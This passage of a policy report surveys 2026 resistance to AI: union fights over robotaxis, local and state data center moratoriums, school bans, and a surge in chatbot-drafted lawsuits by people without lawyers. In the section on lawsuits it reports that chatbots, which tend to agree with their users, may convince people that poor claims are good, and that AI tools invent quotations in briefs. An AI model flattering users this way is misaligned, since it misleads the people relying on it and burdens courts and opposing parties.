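Labor also succeeded in Massachusetts in 2026. The governor's office dropped language from an economic development bill that would have legalized services like Waymo's after labor groups objected, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers in the state (Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). In Illinois, a bill for a pilot program was still in a House committee in mid-November.

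Unions have had less success when they needed a new law. Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would keep driverless cars off the streets until the city had studied their effect on rideshare drivers' jobs. An advisory committee with seats for the Teamsters and three other labor groups would then recommend whether to allow the cars, according to Reason (2025). Even with a permit, each car would need a human safety operator inside. The council postponed its vote (The Daily Upside, *Boston Wages War on Waymo*) and apparently had not passed the ordinance by late 2026.

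A rule requiring a safety operator in every robotaxi removes most of the financial reason to run one, because the company has to pay for both the technology and a person in the car. Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey called such a rule a back-door ban when he vetoed it in 2026. The city council tried to override him on October 15, but the 7 to 5 vote in favor was two short of the nine it needed. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that supporters plan to try again.

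California's legislature has been friendlier to labor than its governor. In 2023 it passed a bill requiring a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had enough authority to regulate such trucks, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The department then issued new rules that let companies apply to test and deploy heavy trucks without a driver. The Teamsters sued on August 5, 2026.

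Newsom has been more receptive on other uses of AI. Unions wanted a package of nine AI bills, and he signed seven of them, the last on September 30. Among other things, the seven limit how employers may use AI to fire or monitor workers. He vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had told him the bills would affect their support if he ran for president. A year earlier, when a possible campaign was further off, he had vetoed several AI bills that unions backed.

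### The job and safety arguments

The Service Employees International Union estimates that each driverless car replaces about four human jobs (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). This is plausible as an upper estimate, since a car that works 20 hours a day is on the road for 140 hours a week, as long as three and a half full-time drivers. But some of its passengers might otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves, and Waymo also hires people to clean, repair and monitor its cars. The company says it would bring hundreds of full-time jobs to Illinois.

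The Teamsters say California's new rules on self-driving trucks could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026). That figure is harder to accept, because California has only about 200,000 heavy-truck drivers, so the estimate must include many other workers. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) replies that the Teamsters adapted to earlier changes in transportation and should do so again.

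Unions also argue that driverless vehicles are dangerous. Abby O'Brien, a Boston-area paramedic and Teamsters member, told city councilors that robotaxis that freeze or fail to yield to an ambulance "could kill people," according to the Teamsters (2025). Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is good evidence against the broader claim that human drivers are safer, but it doesn't fully address O'Brien's concern, because a patient who dies in a delayed ambulance would not appear in crash statistics. Rules on how the cars respond to emergency vehicles are a better solution to that problem than putting a person in every car, which is expensive.

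### What earlier resistance achieved

Diesel locomotives didn't need a fireman to feed a boiler, as steam locomotives did, but in 1937 the firemen's union won an agreement that kept firemen on most diesels. The railroads began seriously trying to remove the firemen in 1959. To prevent a national strike, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators let railroads eliminate up to 90 percent of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. Many longer-serving firemen kept their jobs until they left. The union accepted a gradual end to the position in 1972, 35 years after the first agreement.

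State laws could keep staffing requirements in place longer than union contracts could. Arkansas law required railroads to use firemen, and the US Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1968, after arbitrators had allowed railroads to drop most firemen elsewhere. The Court left it to legislators to weigh safety against cost.

Shipping containers spread faster, and dockworkers' unions accepted them in exchange for money. In 1960 the West Coast union gave employers wide freedom to mechanize in return for a fund of about $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and protected registered dockworkers' earnings. On the East Coast, shippers agreed to pay a royalty on containerized cargo. New York had more than 30,000 dockworkers in the mid-1950s and only a few thousand by the 2000s, but the royalty remains, and the International Longshoremen's Association's 2025 contract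 increased it.

Railroads and ports both adopted the new machines despite union resistance. The railroad firemen delayed the loss of their jobs by decades, and the dockworkers got a share of the savings. Two cases can't show that resistance always ends this way, and the railroads are a partial exception because federal rules still generally require a second person on the train.

A bill in Washington, D.C., would offer drivers something closer to the dockworkers' bargain. The bill, revised in November 2026, would allow robotaxis but limit each operator to 200 vehicles, and would give rideshare drivers the right to organize and bargain collectively. Rogers says no other city has attempted this combination. The bill would not give drivers a share of robotaxi revenue, and bargaining with Uber would do little for drivers whose passengers had switched to Waymo.

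## Public backlash and local opposition

Taxi drivers and dockworkers resist AI to protect their jobs. People whose jobs aren't at stake can also block it, and in 2026 they did so mostly by stopping companies from building data centers near their homes. This limits the supply of computing but not what people do with AI, because residents of a town that rejects a data center can still use ChatGPT on servers in another state. A school district that bans chatbots restricts a use of AI rather than the supply of computing.

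### How a town can stop a data center

Most of these disputes begin with zoning. Data center developers often want farmland near power lines, where the rules seldom allow a large industrial building, so they must ask for a zoning change. A planning board holds hearings and makes a recommendation, and then elected officials vote. Residents don't have to prove that the data center would harm them, since the land stays farmland if the officials do nothing.

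The developer may also need city water, a connection to the grid and a state air permit for backup diesel generators. Each approval gives opponents another chance to block the project. *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, suggests that governments should write grounds for rejection into the approval process if they can't ban data centers outright.

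Many towns had no rules for data centers when the first proposals arrived. They can adopt a moratorium, usually for 6 to 12 months, while they write some, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory of such pauses. In some places residents can also force a referendum. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on December 1, 2026, on up to $50 billion in bonds for a data center's equipment. The vote did not cover permission to build.

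Local governments have limited power to block data centers. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause applications after hearing doubts about their legal authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a rezoning for a data center that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead.

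### A Florida project from proposal to withdrawal

The largest project that opponents helped stop in early 2026 was Project Jarvis, a data center campus planned for old agricultural land near Port St. Lucie, Florida. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports that the campus would have used up to 1 gigawatt of electricity, enough for a mid-size city, and brought up to $13.5 billion in investment. The developers expected complaints, so they offered to build their own water facilities and to set the 60-foot buildings far enough back that drivers couldn't see them.

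The developers had made real concessions on water and views, but the project still lost a key planning board vote in October 2025. They withdrew their land-use application in February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI regulation. The case shows that the usual advice to developers, to negotiate early, doesn't always work.

Nobody seems to track how many withdrawn projects reappear elsewhere. Moving a project is fairly cheap because most cancellations come while developers are still acquiring land or seeking zoning approval. In the cases listed in Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026), developers had not yet invested in any physical infrastructure. Developers told the American Planning Association that they often rework rejected plans to suit residents better.

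A local refusal can change a project without ending it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center that would have used city water. The developer kept the site and switched to a design cooled mainly by air.

Some towns adopt moratoriums on data centers when developers show interest in nearby communities. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one after developers approached nearby communities, although it had received no proposal. Data Center Watch (2026) gives both examples in *Briefing 09/24/2026*.

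### Counting the blocked projects

The largest totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, which sells detailed reports on the subject. The totals include projects that local opposition delayed as well as those it blocked. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* puts the value of these projects at about $130 billion for that quarter, close to the $156 billion it recorded for all of 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Opposition blocked or delayed much less in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

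Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site, counts only data center cancellations that followed local opposition, which it finds in press accounts, public records and project announcements. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, runs a similar tracker (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Of the 16 canceled projects Relae counted in the third quarter of 2026, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

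| Compiler | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January–March | Cancelled | At least 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The two counts for January to March suggest that opposition delayed most of the affected projects rather than ending them. Cancellations made up roughly a third of the total by value. A few very large projects dominate these sums, and Project Jarvis alone accounts for almost a third of Heatmap's $41.7 billion.

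EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports at least $260 billion in cancellations during 2026. That is almost exactly the sum of Data Center Watch's figures for two quarters and Relae's figure for one. If the total was calculated that way, it counts many delayed projects as cancelled.

The upward trend in data center cancellations over several years is more certain than any of the totals. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) found six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025, and Heatmap also found at least 25 in 2025. These counts miss projects that companies never propose because a town has already adopted a moratorium.

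### How much computing this has cost

The projects that Heatmap counted as cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 would have used at least 3.5 gigawatts. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports findings from the research firm Sightline Climate that developers worldwide planned to open 140 data centers during the year, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts. If cancellations continued at the first quarter's rate, they would total at least 14 gigawatts over a year, close to the demand of all the data centers planned to open worldwide in 2026.

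That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because the cancelled projects were mostly early proposals and developers propose far more than they build. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion in 2026, largely on data centers and their equipment, and local opposition did not stop that spending.

Local opposition is also only one cause of delay. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the data center projects due in 2026 to open late, and it blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local resistance. In February, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction (Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026)).

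EconoTimes reports that most projects aimed at 2027 are already progressing and that the risk falls mainly on those planned for 2028 or later. This is plausible, since a moratorium usually stops new applications but not construction already under way. The opposition of 2026 may therefore mainly affect the supply of computing in 2028 and later.

### From county pauses to statewide ones

By August 2026, local governments had passed over 530 laws that ban or restrict data centers, according to a Heatmap count cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. The law firm McGuireWoods gave a much lower figure that month, more than 100 local governments, in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). One government can pass several laws, which may explain part of the gap.

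Most of the moratoria on new data centers are short. Mooresville, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month pause on November 2 (WSOC-TV, *Mooresville approves 12-month ban on new data centers*, 2026). San Jose, in Silicon Valley, followed with a temporary ban while it writes new standards (Menconi, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*, 2026). Memphis considered a one-year pause but chose a shorter one (BD+C, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026). Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a much longer moratorium, through 2031, citing its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a data center there.

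On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide data center moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had dropped her robotaxi plan in February, paused discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when the state completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities.

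The legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June that would impose a one-year pause on data centers above 20 megawatts, create separate electricity and water rates for data centers, and add labor protections (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). The bill was on its way to Hochul on December 2, when supporters rallied for her signature (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*). Signing it would make the policy harder to undo, because a governor can revoke an executive order but not a statute.

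Other states have been more hesitant. In April, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a data center moratorium that Maine's legislature had passed, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. Legislators in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in 2025 or 2026, according to a memo for the North Dakota Legislature. Governors can get a similar result without legislation. Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. Texas, which has some of the country's easiest rules for robotaxis, halted new grid connections for data centers pending an audit.

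### The November 2026 votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the most ever on one day (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) covers the year to mid-November and classifies 46 of the measures as limiting data centers and one as favoring them.

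These results show strong opposition in the places that voted, but not necessarily elsewhere. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents have already organized against data centers. Still, some margins were very large, such as in Monterey Park, California, which had banned data centers earlier in the year with 86 percent in favor, according to the Miami Herald's *Map Shows Where Data Center Bans Could Strike Next*.

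Anger over data centers crossed party lines, according to Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). Its effect on which candidates won is much less clear. Data Center Watch reported limited evidence in September that the issue consistently decides elections, and after the midterms The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found mixed effects in rural counties. Local officials have more reason to worry, since voters in one St. Louis suburb removed half the city council over a data center (TechRadar's *Americans are increasingly opposing data centers*).

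In November, several Democrats who will hold leading positions in the new House called for a national moratorium on data centers. More towns will vote in December. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will consider a 180-day moratorium, and a week later Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on banning data centers that need 25 megawatts or more.

### What residents object to, and what builders reply

Higher electricity bills may be the strongest objection to data centers. In a Politico poll cited by Uptime Institute, an extra $10 a month on energy bills halved voters' support for a nearby data center. An increase of that size is realistic in some places. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed to data centers $9.3 billion of one year's costs for reserving power-plant capacity. Assuming households paid 40 percent of that, each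 would pay roughly $12 a month.

Builders reply that they can cover their own costs. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask utilities to charge it enough that other customers would not pay for its data centers. Where the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. But spare capacity is running out in many places. US data centers used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* cites a projection that their use will grow 133 percent by 2030, to about 426 terawatt-hours.

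Water comes up in more than 40 percent of disputes over data centers, according to Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash* (2026), a blog post by a company that serves the industry. Concern about water looks exaggerated at the national level, since US data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than the country's public water supply provides in half a day. But a single site can strain a small town's wells. Cooling with air or recirculated water reduces the problem, though air cooling usually uses more electricity.

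Residents also complain about noise and how few people a finished data center employs. Builders point to taxes and community payments. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, collects close to $900 million a year in tax revenue from them. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for one proposed project, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Towns that have granted large tax exemptions may collect much less tax.

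Some developers have made distrust worse by asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Residents then may not learn who is behind a project, or how much water it needs, until shortly before the vote. Developers could fix this fairly easily by publishing these details earlier, though competitors would then see their plans.

### Polls and a billion users

A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their communities, according to McGuireWoods (2026). Another poll, reported in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, found 59 percent opposed. Both polls show majority opposition, but their results differ by 11 points, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

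Concern about AI in general rose earlier than local opposition to data centers. Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10 percent more excited. The concerned share had risen from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and then hardly changed for two years. Data center cancellations quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the later surge in local opposition came more from data center proposals and rising bills than from growing fear of AI itself.

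Despite public concern about AI, more than a billion people use it. This is partly because they want its help. In Pew's survey, 73 percent of respondents would let AI assist them at least a little with everyday activities. People can find a chatbot useful and still worry about what it does to jobs or to children. If they stopped using it, they would lose the benefit and do almost nothing to reduce the harm. They give up far less by voting against a local data center, since their chatbot keeps working.

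This difference also helps explain when opinion turns into binding rules. A data center needs a public body's approval, and a few hundred angry residents can fill the room where that body votes. A new chatbot usually needs no approval, so opponents have to persuade a legislature to act, and most legislators hear more often about other problems. Unions fighting robotaxis have had the same difficulty getting legislatures to act.

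### Burned robotaxis and boycotts

Some opponents have disabled or destroyed robotaxis. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled them by placing traffic cones on their hoods. A crowd in the city's Chinatown burned a Waymo car in February 2024, and people protesting immigration raids in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. Waymo briefly suspended service in parts of Los Angeles.

The attacks had little lasting effect. Waymo still runs its largest fleets in San Francisco and Los Angeles. In annual surveys by AAA, the motoring organization, the share of US drivers who said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle fell from 68 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2025. Most of the drivers who are still afraid live in places without robotaxis, so their fear does not block any existing service.

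Consumer boycotts have mostly changed what companies say. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users threatened to leave, and the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, softened the message. In August he blamed the backlash for daily user growth at the low end of the company's forecast, but daily users were still up about 40 percent on the year before.

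Microsoft made larger concessions over Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen. After security researchers objected in 2024, Microsoft delayed the feature by almost a year and made it optional. The researchers had identified a specific danger that Microsoft could fix without abandoning the product, whereas Duolingo's critics wanted the company to give up savings that were central to its plans.

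### School bans

Schools are one of the few places where unease about AI has quickly led to rules, because a district can decide for all its students without a new law. The two largest US districts both acted in September 2026. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Google has also turned off AI for schoolchildren by default, according to Digital Journal.

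New York City previously blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, mainly over cheating and accuracy, and dropped the ban four months later. The new ban may last longer because it doesn't cover high schools and parents have had more time to form a view. But a district controls only its own classrooms, computers and accounts, so students can still have a chatbot write their essays on a phone at home.

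## Unapproved use by individuals and employees

Most barriers to AI apply to companies that offer a service or institutions that buy one. They seldom stop people from using a chatbot for their own affairs. A school ban, for example, does not apply to a student's phone at home.

The National Center for State Courts' *GenAI revolutionizing court filings* gives the example of an Arkansas homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 to remodel a bathroom. The contractor never did the work. She gave a chatbot the facts, and it wrote a petition that she could file after small changes. A rule like Utah's on the unauthorized practice of law would not stop her from using the chatbot, because she is representing only herself. She has done nothing wrong, though the chatbot's owner may still face a suit like Nippon Life's.

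The Utah Supreme Court working group writes in its draft report that capable AI reached consumers directly, "without the entities seeking authorization from anyone." This kind of use did not go through programs like Utah's legal sandbox.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

The fullest evidence of this kind of use comes from US federal courts, which record whether each party has a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. It also used software that detects AI-written text to check a sample of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In the table, case figures are for fiscal years and AI figures are for calendar years.

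| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average to 2022 | 23,210 | About 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers stayed about level, so many of the new plaintiffs are probably people who would not otherwise have sued. Growth was strongest in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of the facts. Patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise, hardly changed. All but six states had more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

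For the AI test, Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, by picking a random day and then a random case. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers. The detector, made by Pangram, flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so it rarely flags ordinary legal prose as a chatbot's. Because the sample has only 200 complaints a year, the true share for early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent.

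The sample probably understates AI use by people without lawyers. It comes from a public archive that relies on uploads from volunteers, mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the archive has too few complaints from self-represented litigants.

State courts handle more than 90 percent of American civil cases, and AI may be more common there. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil suits filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases. Both counties are close to Silicon Valley, so AI use may be higher there than in the rest of the country.

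### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy show that the increase came after almost two decades of stability and is hard to explain without AI. They do not claim to have proved that AI caused it, because everyone with an internet connection got access to chatbots at about the same time, which leaves no group without AI for comparison.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise in self-represented filings. Household debt and missed payments rose after 2021, and people in financial trouble can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the Trump administration also cut back the federal agencies that enforce consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue without a lawyer. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, when AI could not have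 been the cause (Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

These causes may explain part of the increase, but they don't fit its main features. People who fall behind on their debts usually become defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The cuts of 2025 can't explain the jump in fiscal 2024, which ended before Trump took office. The 2025 count was 79 percent above the earlier average, a much larger increase than the one around the financial crisis.

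Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can wrongly flag people who write English as a second language and can miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. If detectors missed AI text, the true figures would be higher. False flags are a more serious concern. The check on older complaints is reassuring about false flags on lawyers' prose, but less so for non-native speakers who write their own complaints, because the archive holds few such complaints. Georgetown Law wrongly describes all 1,600 sampled complaints as coming from people without lawyers.

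### More filings but few wins

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar rise. The share of cases brought by plaintiffs without lawyers went from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent after it, and reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

The study then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers, mostly about civil rights or rights under other federal statutes. Instead of using a commercial detector, it scored each complaint for evenness of sentence length, variety of vocabulary and words especially common in chatbot output. Among complaints that people wrote freely instead of on a court form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT came out.

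The high-scoring complaints cited more law but did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and their cases more often ended before the defendant answered. Their win rate was also lower, at 6.4 percent against 8.4 percent, but only 47 of them reached a clear judgment, and about three wins are too few to show a real difference.

AI may have let people file weak claims that they would once have found too much trouble to write up, without making the cases themselves worse. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that chatbots, which tend to agree with their users, persuade some people that a poor claim is a good one. A lawyer would often have told these people to drop the claim.

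Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63 percent, up from 60 percent before AI, and fewer than 1 percent were clear wins. The two studies are compatible because high-scoring complaints made up only about 18 percent of the completed cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. A dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by just 1.3 points.

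If many more people sue and their odds stay about the same, more of them will get something. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, though the court data do not show what the settlements were worth. Cohen-Sasson calls this "access to drafting", which is less than access to a remedy. Most of those who gained it seem to be newcomers, since 79 percent of the high-scoring complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 percent, so the poorest did not gain the most.

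After four universities rejected his son, Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, but none would take the case. He and his son used AI to sue for racial discrimination and have partly defeated a motion to dismiss in one of the suits, Law360 Pulse reports. A defense lawyer told the same publication about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently written with AI, and had her whole case thrown out. He thought a lawyer could have won her some money.

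### Who bears the cost

Every motion, response and order in a case gets an entry on the court's docket. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 percent more entries in their first 180 days than before AI, because there were nearly twice as many cases and each produced 38 percent more entries. That quarter is the latest and the highest, and the average increase since late 2022 was 64 percent. Cases with lawyers also produced more entries, by 23 percent per case. So far, self-represented cases are not taking longer to finish.

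People who use chatbots to represent themselves in court can also raise their opponents' legal costs. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), a lawyer who defends employers said that such cases cost 10 to 15 percent more than usual. Another said that some plaintiffs answered her filings within an hour. These are impressions from lawyers on one side, but they make sense, because a plaintiff with a chatbot can produce another motion almost for free while the defendant pays a lawyer by the hour to answer it.

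Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden, noting that they now lose outright less often and settle slightly more often, and that companies use AI to file debt-collection suits in bulk. These are fair reasons not to blame them, but more docket entries still mean more work for judges, who have to read good complaints as well as bad ones. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, so the extra work will eventually cause delays unless courts find faster ways to handle simple cases.

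### Patients and their doctors

Patients may describe a rash to an AI even in a state that forbids AI to practice medicine. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health.

The advice may be worse in practice than the model's medical knowledge suggests. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek care. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they would normally use. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from several suggestions. The models dated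 from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

Doctors use general chatbots too. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 British general practitioners by Blease and colleagues, 20 percent said they used generative AI in their clinical work. More than a quarter of those users asked it for possible diagnoses. The survey did not establish how many had their practice's approval. In the United States, a hospital may generally share identifiable patient records with an outside company only under a contract that requires the company to protect them. A doctor's personal chatbot account is not covered by such a contract, so pasting in a patient's notes can break privacy law.

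### Employees who don't ask

Using AI at work without the approval that an institution or the law expects is called shadow use. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries in partnership with the consulting firm KPMG. About 44 percent admitted to having used AI at work in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 48 percent had put company or customer information they considered sensitive into a public AI tool. These answers do not show how often this happened, so someone who broke the rules once may be counted the same as someone who breaks them daily. People may also hide such behavior, which would make the true figures higher.

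Many workers use chatbots for their job without their employer's encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, such as journalism, teaching and software development. They found that 83 percent of workers had used chatbots for their job where employers encouraged it, compared with 47 percent where employers did not. Lack of encouragement is not a ban, so many of the workers in the second group who used chatbots broke no rule.

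Unapproved AI use has also occurred in the courts. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help prepare faulty rulings, which the judges had withdrawn. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT against office policy. Prosecutors have made similar mistakes. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four cases there. Strom reports that an assistant US attorney in North Carolina said he was resigning over a brief in which AI had invented quotations.

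### Where informal use stops

A chatbot can advise the homeowner in Arkansas and draft her petition, but she has to sign it. If the contractor had cheated her company instead, she would probably need a lawyer, because American courts generally do not let a corporation represent itself. She also couldn't use the chatbot to argue a friend's case.

Medicine has a similar limit. A chatbot may correctly identify an infection and name the right antibiotic, but a pharmacist won't supply the drug without a licensed prescriber's order. The patient may save an hour of worry and research but still needs an appointment. Health insurers pay recognized providers, so nobody can bill them for the chatbot's consultation.

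Licensed professionals can act on AI advice in ways their clients can't, because the law reserves some acts, such as prescribing, for them. A doctor can privately ask ChatGPT for a diagnosis and then sign the prescription, and the pharmacist has no way of knowing that AI was involved. AI can therefore influence reserved acts without any change in the law. But the professional still has to see each patient and sign each order, so the gain in speed is much smaller than if the software acted alone.

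Closed computer systems also limit informal use. A nurse's personal chatbot can't read the hospital's records or enter an order, so the nurse has to copy information back and forth by hand. On a classified military network, even copying information out would be a crime. Informal use therefore works best for questions and drafts, and worst for long tasks that require an AI agent to access an institution's files and software.

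### Invented citations, leaks and lost privilege

A database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, recorded 52 court rulings in February 2026 that found improper use of AI, up from two in February 2025. Many of these cases involve citations to decisions that do not exist. Lawyers also make such mistakes, which can hurt their clients. In *United States v. Johnson-Ferris*, a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but invented quotations from them. The appeals court reprimanded the lawyer, vacated the result and gave the defendant a new lawyer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*.

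Leaks are harder to count, because an employer may never learn what its staff typed into a chatbot. Samsung found out in 2023 that engineers had pasted its source code into ChatGPT. Approved use also carries this risk. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. He had special permission to use ChatGPT when most of his department could not.

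People who ask a chatbot about a lawsuit may create evidence that the other side can use. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer out of court. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that the privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, because Claude is not an attorney.

A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit, but judges disagree about how it applies to AI. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal court in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. In *Shealy v. Seaside Investments* (2026), a Massachusetts court also called AI "a tool not a person" but did not protect its output, because that output does not reveal a lawyer's thinking. Until higher courts settle the question, someone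 who tells a chatbot the weak points of their own case risks having to disclose them to the other side.

### Bans, approved tools and tolerance

Bar associations or courts in 38 states have issued policies or guidance on lawyers' use of AI, according to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. Some courts ban AI. The federal court for northern Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any filing that AI helped to write, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements.

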